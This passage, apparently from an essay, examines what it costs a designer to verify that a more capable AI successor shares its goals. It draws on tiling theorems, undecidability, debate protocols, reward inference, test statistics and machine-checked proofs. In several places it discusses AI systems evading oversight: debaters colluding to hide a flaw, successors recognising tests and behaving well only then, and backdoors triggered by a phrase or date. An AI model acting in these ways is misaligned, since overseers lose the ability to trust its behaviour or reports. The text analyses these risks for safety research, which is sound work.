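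*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, drops this assumption. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes it as a stock market. On each day n, the agent sets prices between 0 and 1 for mathematical sentences, while a slow process proves more and more theorems. The prices count as reasonable if no trader that computes its trades efficiently can make unlimited profit while risking only a bounded amount. The price of "the successor's next trial will be honest" can serve as the manager's degree of belief before any proof is available.

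Logical inductors can learn to trust their own future choices, but one of the known proofs of this is narrow. It compares the agent only with alternatives whose actions the agent can work out efficiently in advance, without looking at the environment, and the agent can't do that for a more capable successor. The proof also covers only a fixed number of steps ahead, and it assumes that the agent will judge its choices well after every possible recent history of that length. With two options at each step, there are 1,024 histories of ten steps and more than a million of twenty. If the agent tries to trust its choices further ahead each day, it may never learn fast enough to keep up.

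An agent that never rewrites itself gets no data on the effects of doing so, so it may never correct a mistaken belief about rewriting. An agent that expects to forget things also can't simply defer to its future opinions, because it now has information that its future self will lack.

### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

*Understanding Trust* sets most of these computational difficulties aside to get a clean result. An *observation* o is all the information the agent has at a given moment, including its memory. A *policy* π assigns an action to each observation. A *self-modifying action* a changes the actions the policy assigns to certain other observations. Each such action has a counterpart, â, which looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged, as when a robot only pretends to use a soldering iron on its own circuits.

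The *effective policy*, eff(π), is a policy that produces the same outward behaviour as π without self-modification. To find it, we replace each self-modifying action with its double and write into the policy the changes that the action would have made, until no self-modifying actions are left. If the manager's policy is to rewrite itself on Monday so that it approves a certain compound on Friday, the effective policy is to take the same outward action on Monday without the rewrite and approve the compound on Friday.

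The agents follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT), Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should do whatever it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it is in. A standard example shows why this suits tiling. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10, and on tails it gives you $100 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $10, so most decision theories recommend refusing. Before the toss, though, being someone who pays is worth $45 on average, so an agent following one of those theories would want to rewrite its later self to pay. A UDT agent has no need to rewrite itself because it would already pay on heads.

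A version called UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, picking the one with the highest expected utility under the agent's *prior*, its beliefs before any observation. Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 tiles if any two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility, an assumption called *policy fairness*. Under this assumption, an agent's expected utility can depend on what it does, but not on how it thinks or which programming language its author used.

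For any self-modifying policy π, the effective policy eff(π) contains no self-modifying actions, so it is its own effective policy. π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective policy and, by fairness, the same expected utility. Since the agent can always do equally well without rewriting itself, it never strictly prefers to do so.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because one calculation settles everything and no agent ever has to trust another. A real agent also could not plan its response to every possible observation in advance. UDT 1.0, Dai's earlier version, chooses one action at a time and so comes closer to trusting a later self. But it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, and wipes its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing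 for a mixture. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that its other self presses red, red has an expected value of $3.50 and green $3, so it presses red. Such an agent has good reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

Their second theorem therefore assumes *policy coordination* as well as fairness. Policy coordination means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when judged singly. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent strictly preferred a self-modifying action at some observation. Fairness implies that the agent's effective policy would be just as good overall. By coordination, the equivalent action without self-modification would then look at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference. But the agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that its decisions are good, an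 assumption that Demski and colleagues call bold and unjustifiable.

The third theorem replaces both assumptions with five more detailed ones. "Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation and can't force further rewriting. |
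| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing a later choice is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it and then making that choice anyway. |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though not of what it will choose. |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that its best later choice, judged alone, is also part of the best combination with a present action that does not rewrite it. |
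| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the later choice to its later self as by fixing the best pair of choices now. |

The proof shows that a self-modifying action is never worth more than the best action that involves no rewriting. Fairness implies that the self-modifying action is worth the same as its double together with the later choice it would have forced. That pair is worth no more than the best pair available. Faith in joint argmax implies that the best pair is worth no more than acting well now and leaving the later choice open. The remaining two assumptions imply that this is worth the same as taking the best action that involves no rewriting.

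This agent knows the rule its later self will follow without knowing the moves it will make, as the Vingean principle requires. But Demski and colleagues concede that faith in joint argmax almost breaks the principle, because the agent must estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it knew that choice. Deep Blue's programmers, by contrast, expected it to win but could not have put an exact value on each coming move. The theorem also requires an agent that has beliefs about its own beliefs, and the best available framework for this is not feasible to compute.

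The limit on self-modification is also severe. Demski and colleagues think they can loosen it but not remove it, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time. The same problem applies when an agent replaces itself with a successor, since that is about as permanent as a change can be.

A bigger limitation for anyone interested in verification cost is that the theorems concern a capability gap of roughly zero. Every stage of the agent has the same prior and utility function, and calculates expected utilities without effort. It already picks the best action by its own estimate, so a more capable successor could offer it very little. An agent with no strict preference for rewriting itself may also be indifferent, and the theorems don't rule out a rewrite in that case.

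### Learning in place of omniscience

UDT is hard to apply to an agent whose beliefs are still changing as it reasons. A UDT agent acts on its prior, but the early beliefs of a logical inductor can be almost anything, so it makes little sense to honour the commitments they would have led to. Demski and colleagues want an agent that acts as if it had learned from its later reasoning whenever this is to its advantage, but they can only conjecture which extra conditions would produce one. To plan for all its future states of belief, the agent would also need probabilities for sentences that list those beliefs in full, and these are far longer than any sentences it has yet assigned probabilities to.

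*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* makes some progress by weakening the third theorem. It lets the agent's faith in its later choice fall short by some amount ε, and finds that this error does not grow in the rest of the proof, so the agent may prefer rewriting itself by at most ε. Errors in the coordination and self-knowledge steps add to this limit. If utilities range from 0 to 1 and the three errors are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, rewriting could look better by at most 0.04.

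The agent then makes choices over many rounds and learns from the results. Its average error tends to zero if its probabilities match how often the relevant events occur and if it sees the rewards of its actions. Its probabilities need to be accurate only for statements relevant to its decisions, which is a much weaker requirement than omniscience.

The basic result assumes that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another. An agent can do without this assumption if it settles for the best policy within a restricted class, or if it commits to exploring, which means trying every combination of choices infinitely often but in an ever smaller share of rounds. Two situations with 100 options each have up to 10,000 combinations. The agent never has to try an irreversible rewrite, because pretending to have made the rewrite, and then choosing as it would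 have required, has the same value. But the manager would have to falsify a trial occasionally to learn the consequences.

The guarantee also applies only to the average error. An agent could make a serious error in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and its average error would still tend to zero. This may be acceptable for a decision made every day, but an agent may hand over to a successor only once.

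### Is the price in assumptions or in proof length?

The manager's argument about its successor depends on the rule the successor follows, not on its speed, so the argument is the same length whether the successor is twice as fast or a million times faster. If a design tiles, someone has to prove the theorem once, and after that each designer only has to confirm that its successor has that design. Nothing in the logic makes this harder as the capability gap widens. This is the best argument I can think of that verification takes the same effort however capable the successor is, though it also relies on the most assumptions.

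Most of the difficulty lies in the assumptions, because somebody has to confirm each of them for a real system. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a description of his research stream at a training programme for AI safety researchers, makes the general point that nobody can prove safety without assumptions, so anyone who argues that a system is safe has to keep track of the ones they make. The assumption of policy fairness, for instance, fails if a regulator licenses only one named version of the manager, because two versions that behave identically would then fare differently. Current methods can't confirm that a trained network follows UDT or any other explicit rule.

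Real agents can search only for proofs of limited length, and Critch's version of Löb's theorem accounts for this. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement that depends on k. Suppose T proves, for all k, that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), where the length limit f(k) grows fast enough. Then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. A designer that wants one argument covering every length limit therefore can't avoid the Löbian obstacle just by limiting its trust to short proofs.

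For a single limit of k characters, however, the agent can establish that any statement with a proof in T that short is true. It can do this by checking every string of up to k characters to see which are proofs in T. With 50 symbols and a limit of 20 characters, there are about 10³⁴ strings. Much shorter arguments exist, but the work required still depends on how long the successor's proofs will be, and a more capable successor will presumably use longer ones. Verification by this method therefore takes more work as the capability gap grows.

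Nobody yet knows how large these costs are in practice. In September 2026, Levine listed as an open problem how long the shortest proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem can be when the proof of its premise has k symbols. He wrote that a polynomial bound with explicit constants would turn the argument from a proof that something is possible into an estimate of the resources it requires.

### Successors that think differently

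Critch developed his theorem for agents that may have different designs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If a program that can read its opponent's code cooperates only with exact copies of itself, it will defect against a copy with one extra comment. A program called FairBot instead cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate with it.

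Two FairBots can cooperate with each other, though they seem bound to wait for each other until their searches run out. All of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists Critch asked got this wrong at first. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. A proof that they cooperate would therefore make it true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. This theorem, which stops the manager from trusting its successor, lets the two programs cooperate even if one is written in Python and the other in C++. Levine notes, however, that Critch's argument needs a repair before it can give an explicit length limit above which they cooperate.

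This suggests that a designer could accept a successor with a quite different design if it could prove that the successor had the one property the designer cared about. But cooperation in this game is a single action that both programs describe in the same terms. An ontological crisis could leave the successor with no equivalent of "honest trials". The theorems of Demski and colleagues fix the observations, the actions and the utility function in advance, so they can't represent a successor that replaces any of these.

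Even a successor with the same concepts poses a problem for its designer if it learns on its own. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* leaves open the case of a successor with its own logical inductor. The designer and the successor then have separate sets of prices, and the designer needs a way to value decisions based on prices it does not share. The paper suggests that the designer might tell the successor which statements matter to its decisions and pass on a commitment to judge them accurately, without trying to predict what the successor will do. A company that trains a new model from scratch is in this position, and so is the antibiotics manager.

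## Complexity theory and statistics: the least a check can cost

Moser and colleagues' argument, in which a candidate program reads its own checker and acts contrary to the checker's result, is closely related to Rice's theorem of 1953. The theorem applies to any property, such as "never falsifies a trial", that depends only on what a program outputs for each input and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

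To see why, suppose the antibiotics manager had a procedure that could decide whether any given program is honest. For any program M and input i, the manager could write a successor that runs M on i and then, if M stops, falsifies a trial. This successor is honest exactly when M runs forever, so the procedure would also determine whether M stops on i. That is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 no algorithm can solve, so the manager's procedure cannot exist.

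### Successors built to be checked

The theorem is about arbitrary programs, and a designer doesn't have to build an arbitrary program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes that the theorem does not rule out deciding the question in particular cases. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) builds on this and proposes that a designer start with a few components that provably have the property, then combine them only by operations that provably preserve it. This yields an unlimited supply of aligned systems, though the argument does not show how capable they would be.

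The theorem also doesn't apply to an ordinary neural network, because the network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of fixed length and then stops. If the input has L bits, the designer can in principle try all 2^L inputs. But a prompt of 1,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms, which is far too many to try in practice. The title of the published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), seems too strong, because a guarantee of halting makes the question decidable but not practical to answer.

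Melo and colleagues' less demanding proposal is a filter in which a judge program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. The combined system is aligned by construction, provided that the judge is right. An agent that acts in a loop also needs a limit on its steps, or it might never produce an output to judge. The judge must run on every output for as long as the successor is in use, and some useful work is lost when the default replaces it. Someone must also write a judge that is correct about outputs its author may not understand.

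In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that even one fixed, finite system can be intractable to check in the worst case, and that no algorithm can certify a property across all the finite configurations a system might turn itself into. No algorithm can decide in general whether a property that holds now will survive the system's next rewrite, either. Gumbau Mezquita argues that using another AI as supervisor raises the same problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general system must be just as general. The paper concludes that a certification can remain valid only if the system has stopped changing.

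That conclusion seems to go further than the theorems do. A designer can still refuse any rewrite that comes without a proof. Gumbau Mezquita fairly counts this as a sacrifice of generality, but none of these papers quantifies it. The theorems also have little to do with the capability gap. Any ordinary programming language is expressive enough for Rice's theorem to apply, so it covers short programs with little capability as well as highly capable ones.

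### How a weak verifier checks a strong prover

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Suppose a successor reports C as the product of two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 10,000 rows and columns. Computing the product by the schoolbook method takes 10¹² multiplications. To check C, the manager can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes at most 3 × 10⁸ multiplications. If C is wrong, the comparison reveals the error at least half the time. Repeating the check twenty times, with a new r each time, reduces the chance of missing an error to below one in a million and still takes less than a hundredth of the work of the schoolbook method.

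An *interactive proof* extends this idea to a conversation between a powerful but untrusted prover and a limited verifier. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but even the most powerful prover has at most a small chance of convincing it of a false one. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a verifier working in polynomial time can check any computation that needs only polynomial memory, even if it runs for exponentially many steps. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Theorists write this result as IP = PSPACE.

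Shamir's prover may need unlimited computing power. In a *doubly-efficient* proof, the honest prover needs only polynomial time, and the verifier needs little more than the time to read the input. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes one such protocol. The verifier's work is proportional to the computation's depth, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, but grows only as a power of the logarithm of its total size. Making a computation a million times larger but no deeper adds only about 20 to that logarithm. For claims of this sort, the verifier's work hardly rises with the prover's power, and reducing the remaining risk takes little extra work because each repetition halves the chance of error.

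These proofs require a precise definition of the computation, and nobody has one for "honest trial". Theorists represent human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. With an oracle in the computation, IP = PSPACE can fail. *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, mentions a recent oracle that lets a quantum computer quickly solve problems whose answers no single prover can prove to a weak verifier. The difficulty is clear when an answer depends on every one of a million human judgements, because a verifier that skips even one may miss the false one.

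### Two provers who want to expose each other

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems act as provers and defend opposite answers before a human judge, who acts as the verifier. Using two provers restores the power of interactive proofs even with an oracle, but the honest debater may need exponentially many steps to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater does little more work than the task itself requires.

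Suppose the successor, A, has reviewed a large set of trials in a million steps, and some of these steps are judgements such as "this trial has a serious flaw". The debate goes like this:

1. A states its conclusion and what its working memory contained halfway through.
2. B, which has done the same work, says which half contains an error.
3. A states the memory at the midpoint of that half, and B chooses again.
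4. After about 20 rounds, one step remains. The judge checks it, asking a person if it is a matter of judgement.

B can always steer the debate towards an error if A made one, and otherwise loses. The judge can save more effort by allowing *cross-examination*, which means questioning separate copies of a debater that can't confer. A then writes out its whole transcript, B points to one place, and the judge reads only the parts relevant to that place.

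People don't always agree, so in another version A predicts what share of them would give a particular answer. Say A excludes a trial from its review and predicts that 75% of reviewers would call the trial flawed. If B objects, the judge asks a sample of reviewers and compares their answers with the prediction. The sample size grows with the square of K, a measure of how strongly the final answer can shift when the reviewers' probabilities shift slightly. If K stays fixed, the sample size doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it can still be large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol give about 20 million samples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were proving that a constant exists, so a practical version would presumably use far fewer.

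The protocols also assume that both debaters can accurately predict human judgement, and that people could have checked the work by reading the whole transcript, given enough time. The theorems establish that an honest strategy wins, but they do not show that training will find it. Chen and colleagues doubt that, in practice, the two models will have equal ability or that one of them will tell the truth.

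### Flaws that neither debater can find

Writing out a full transcript takes a lot of work, so designers want the debaters to expand only the disputed part of an argument. A dishonest debater, A, can exploit this. Suppose A claims that a large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number has factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. A divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. The other debater, B, knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so it will probably challenge a true one and lose. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

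*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which B can express doubt without locating the error. A, the prover, divides its claim into q subclaims, and B, the estimator, gives a probability for each. A then picks a subclaim and says whether B's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. After d levels, a person judges the last one. A earns points only by correctly predicting the direction of B's errors. If neither side can find the flaw, B can spread its doubt over the subclaims so that A has no predictable error to exploit.

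B can do this with effort comparable to A's, but the bound on that effort grows steeply with the number of subclaims, q. It includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for two subclaims and about 164,000 for five. The bound also grows with the inverse square of the error B can tolerate, which depends on the argument's *stability*, ρ. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε.

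The paper's example of a stable argument fits the antibiotics manager. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4. An honest A is then guaranteed an expected reward of only 1/4^(d+1), or 1/4,096 with five levels. B's error must be smaller than this for the scores to separate truth from falsehood, and this requirement multiplies the bound by about 17 million. A trained estimator might need much less, since this is only what the proof guarantees.

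Some sound arguments are unstable. In a proof that fails if any of its q steps fails, ρ = q, and the protocol saves no work over reading everything. Beth Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments, made this objection in the discussion of the research forum summary *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). She thinks the protocol does not solve her original examples. The protocol errs on the side of rejection, so the designer turns away some good successors.

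Irving's reply to another reader matters more for the capability gap. The guarantee requires B to know what A knows. He wrote that if A is a stronger model, it can make arguments that B can't rebut. The manager itself therefore can't debate the successor and needs a second system about as strong as the successor to do so.

Chen and colleagues offer a way to avoid the second system. They assume that the conclusion would still hold if a small fraction ε of the human judgements were wrong. The successor lists every question and answer it used, seals the list cryptographically so that it can't be changed later, and proves that its conclusion follows from the list. The verifier then opens random entries and puts those questions to people. If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, the chance that 300 random checks find no errors is at most about 5%.

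The table compares costs, leaving out constant and some logarithmic factors. T is the number of steps in the task, M the memory it uses, D its depth, n the length of the input and l the length of a question to a person. For prover-estimator debate, η is the error B is allowed.

| Protocol | Work by the AI systems | Work by the verifier | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prover, no judgement involved | A power of T | n + D | None |
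| Doubly-efficient debate | T log T each | M log T | A constant number |
| The same with cross-examination | T log T each | l log T | A constant number |
| The same with variable human answers | K²T log T each | K² + l log T | K² |
| Prover-estimator debate | q2^(3q)nd³/η² calls to the debaters | A short consistency check at each level | One per debate |
| One prover with spot checks | A power of T | n + 1/ε | 1/ε |

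The number of human judgements does not grow with T in any of these, as long as K or ε stays fixed. The machine work does grow, and debate needs two systems to do it. If this were all that goal verification required, a wider gap would at worst roughly double the computation needed to run the successor and leave the designer's effort almost unchanged.

### Is "shares my goals" a claim that anyone can debate?

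Each protocol checks whether a particular procedure gives a particular answer. The claim "this trial plan is honest" can be put in this form, so the manager could check the successor's plans one at a time. This resembles the arrangement in which a second agent thinks but does not act, and the manager has to keep spending resources on it.

The claim that a successor shares its designer's goals covers every situation the successor could meet. To refute it, B only has to name a situation in which the successor would falsify a trial, and the judge can check by running the successor there. But there is no comparably short way to show that no such situation exists. Prover-estimator debate covers only questions for which a proof of either answer would be checkable, and so far nobody has such a proof that the goals are shared. If bad behaviour occurs only in some situation that neither debater can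 find, B is in the same position as with the hidden factors.

The manager could ask the narrower question of whether a panel of experts, after a long and specified inspection of the successor's weights and records, would conclude that it shares the manager's goals. This is a computation that includes human judgements, and debate could obtain the panel's verdict with a tiny fraction of the panel's labour. That would be very useful if anyone knew what the experts should inspect. Judging by the maze network, nobody seems to know this yet, even for 3.5 million parameters.

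The protocols also rely on each debater wanting to win. If A and B are both copies of the successor and share a hidden goal, they may prefer not to point out the flaw. To rule this out, the manager must already know something about their goals.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Without a proof, the designer has to infer the successor's goal from its behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* formalises this by looking for a reward function that an agent's behaviour would maximise. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in 2000 that the answer is never unique. A reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal, and doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal.

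Those two ambiguities are harmless or easy to exclude, but situations the designer has not observed cause more trouble. Suppose a successor's work falls into 20 kinds of situation, and in each kind its goal favours either honest or falsified trials. If the designer has seen honest conduct in 15 kinds, the other five leave 2^5 = 32 possible goals. A thousand more observations of the same 15 kinds would not rule out any of them. The inference also requires the designer to know which actions would best serve each candidate goal, and a designer much weaker than its successor often won't know this.

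Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried to measure and reduce this ambiguity in *The Alignment Auditor*. They trained small language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, then tried to recover the reward by comparing the trained model's continuation of each prompt with the original model's. They kept a probability distribution over many reward functions, rather than picking one, and updated it through five rounds of new comparisons.

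The distribution narrowed in each round. The researchers tested the inferred reward by using it to retrain the original model. With the first round's reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing broken, repetitive text. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the real classifier did. The remaining uncertainty rose with an input's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989.

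It is harder to say how much ambiguity the sequential method removed. For a model with a billion parameters, the logarithm of the distribution's determinant (a measure of its volume) was −196 after one round of inference and −897 with the sequential method. That is a vast reduction in volume, but if the reward has 2,048 weights, one for each number in this model's internal states, the typical uncertainty about each weight fell by only about 16%.

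The method also considers only rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features of the text. It can become confident about the best such reward even if the model's real goal doesn't have that form. The researchers also already knew the goal, which was simple and evident in nearly every comparison. However, the separation between inferred rewards for toxic and non-toxic text grew from 1.3 standard deviations in the one-billion-parameter model to 1.8 in the eight-billion-parameter model, which counts against the idea that the goals of stronger systems are harder to infer. On helpfulness, a subtler goal, accuracy rose only from 72.5% to 72.9% with the larger model.

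A successor may also have goals that somebody has deliberately hidden, and under standard cryptographic assumptions hidden behaviour can be computationally infeasible to detect.

### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose the manager stops trying to name the successor's goal and asks only how often it will falsify a trial. If it does so with probability p in each independent test, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After n clean tests, the manager can therefore be 95% confident that p is below 3/n. The 300 spot checks above follow the same rule.

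A bound of one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. If computing costs $2 per test, the tests cost $6 million. If an expert spends five minutes judging each result at $100 an hour, the review adds 250,000 hours of work and $25 million. If each test lasts an hour and the manager runs 1,000 at once, testing delays the successor by 125 days. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the manager would need about 4.7 million tests.

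A failure rate of one in a million may still be too high. If the successor will make N decisions and the manager wants the total risk of any failure to stay below 1%, the rate must be below 0.01/N. A designer that relies on counting alone needs 300N clean tests to show this, or 300 for every decision the successor will make, so three million tests cover a deployment of just 10,000 decisions. That much testing is practical only for rare, momentous decisions.

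The number of tests the formula requires does not depend on the capability gap between designer and successor. However, a more capable successor's work takes longer to judge, so each test takes longer. The gap also affects whether the test results are valid evidence of the successor's goals.

The 3/n rule assumes that the successor fails as often under test as in use. If it recognises 99% of the three million tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 30,000 carry any information, and the bound weakens to one in 10,000, a hundred times worse. If it recognises every test, there is no bound, however many tests the manager runs. The manager doesn't know which case applies, and real models already show signs of recognising tests. Even without deceit, the bound can fail if the tests aren't independent, as when all three million are variations on a thousand scenarios.

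### Estimating failures too rare to observe

One way designers can get more from each test is *importance sampling*, which means testing mostly where failures seem likely and then correcting the results for the uneven sampling. If they can make the suspected failures 1,000 times more common in their tests, about 3,000 tests can replace three million. The reduction depends on the suspicion being right, because the method doesn't make other failures easier to find.

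The other approach is to extrapolate from near misses. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, including those it doesn't produce, so the designer can record how close each test came to failure. Suppose the highest probability of falsifying a trial is one in a billion among 100 prompts, one in 10 million among 1,000 and one in 100,000 among 10,000. That maximum grows a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in prompts. If the trend continues, the designer can estimate from only 10,000 prompts that the worst of a million would have a 10% chance of causing a falsified trial.

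Extrapolation works when failures shade gradually into normal behaviour. A successor that behaves badly only after seeing a particular phrase or date may show no sign of it on any other prompt, so its curve would look excellent. Extrapolation is also unreliable if the successor can recognise tests and behave differently during them. It greatly reduces the work of measuring accidental failures, but helps much less with a successor that has a different goal and a reason to hide it.

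### Which hardness assumptions still stand

Some claims about how much computation checking takes rest on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard, and one of these assumptions was recently refuted. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. The 1999 *Exponential Time Hypothesis* stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that needs fewer. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that this also refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis and removes the support for many results that assumed either version. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such algorithm, found by an internal Claude model.

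No check requires less computation as a result. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat the methods practical solvers already use.

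| Result | What it assumes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem and the other undecidability results | No hardness assumption | Stands |
| Interactive proofs and both kinds of debate | No hardness assumption, but for debate the conditions on debaters and arguments | Stands |
| Worst-case intractability of checking one finite system | P ≠ PSPACE, which would follow from P ≠ NP | Unproved |
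| Cheap spot checks with one prover; undetectable hidden behaviour | Cryptographic assumptions | Unproved, not refuted by the new algorithm |
| Obfuscated argument about primes | No fast way to factor large numbers | Unproved |
| Exponential lower bounds derived from the hypothesis | The Exponential Time Hypothesis | Support lost |

P ≠ NP, roughly the claim that some answers are easy to check but hard to find, was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Cryptography usually requires only that an attack take more than polynomial time, and the new algorithm takes far longer than that. OpenAI's releases in October included a proof of another hardness assumption, the unique games conjecture, on which theorists had based many results about problems that are hard to solve even approximately.

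Fortnow also notes that if P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find a formal proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. AI systems now find many such proofs even though no one has shown that P equals NP. None of the theorems above sets a lower limit on the computation this search may eventually need for the successors that designers actually build, as opposed to the worst ones imaginable.

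## The engineering record: what machine-checked proofs have cost

The theorems don't establish how much work a proof takes in practice, but engineers have been writing machine-checked proofs about real software for about twenty years. The labour these proofs require fell sharply in 2026.

### From person-years to weeks

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that controls what every other program on a machine may do. It was the first kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for a program of 8,700 lines, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about two lines of verified program per working day. A later proof, which *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021) describes, extended the guarantee to the machine code that runs on RISC-V, an open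 processor design. CompCert, a verified compiler for the language C, needed about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines, as *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with Theorem, a formal verification company, covering 123 open-source libraries. The team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a formal statement that no input below 64 megabytes can cause a crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude then wrote proofs for 239 test programs. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

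Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports a total of 180 million lines, 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

The property proved here is much weaker than seL4's, so the two efforts aren't directly comparable. The seL4 proof covers what the kernel does, whereas a library proved never to crash can still return wrong answers. The guarantee also assumes a single-threaded program, a fixed memory budget and a simplified model of Linux. Claude failed to prove some targets and had to repair others before the property held. OpenNET reports hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

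Theorem's *lf-lean* offers a more direct comparison with human labour. It describes the translation of 1,276 statements from a textbook between two proof languages, with a proof that each translation is faithful. AI models completed 97% unaided. People solved six very hard cases in about two person-days, after which the models finished the rest. Theorem estimates that people working alone would have needed about 2.75 person-years. By that estimate, human labour on the task fell roughly 300-fold, not counting computing or the work of building the tool.

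Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved on paper in 1995. The project took 11 days, 13 million lines and about six billion output tokens. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, the output would cost about $150,000. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped coordinating well. The agents succeeded after the researchers gave them a shared map of which theorems depended on which. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had started a community effort to do the same job in 2024, and people expected it to take years.

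### A weak checker can judge a strong prover

These savings are useful to a designer only if it can trust proofs written by a system cleverer than itself. It can, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq contains a small program, the kernel, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules. If ten rules could apply at each of 100 steps, a blind search would face 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, and avoiding most of them takes intelligence, but the kernel only has to check the 100 steps in the finished proof.

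The work a proof checker's kernel does depends on the length of the proof, including any calculation the proof requires. A kernel that handles 1,000 steps a second gets through ten million in under three hours, whoever wrote them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs an ideal job for language models, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

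The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was posed in 1859, and a mathematician at Anthropic proved it with Claude in November 2026. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that more than 175,000 modules of the Lean version passed formal checks, including checks by two independent programs, neither of which is good at number theory.

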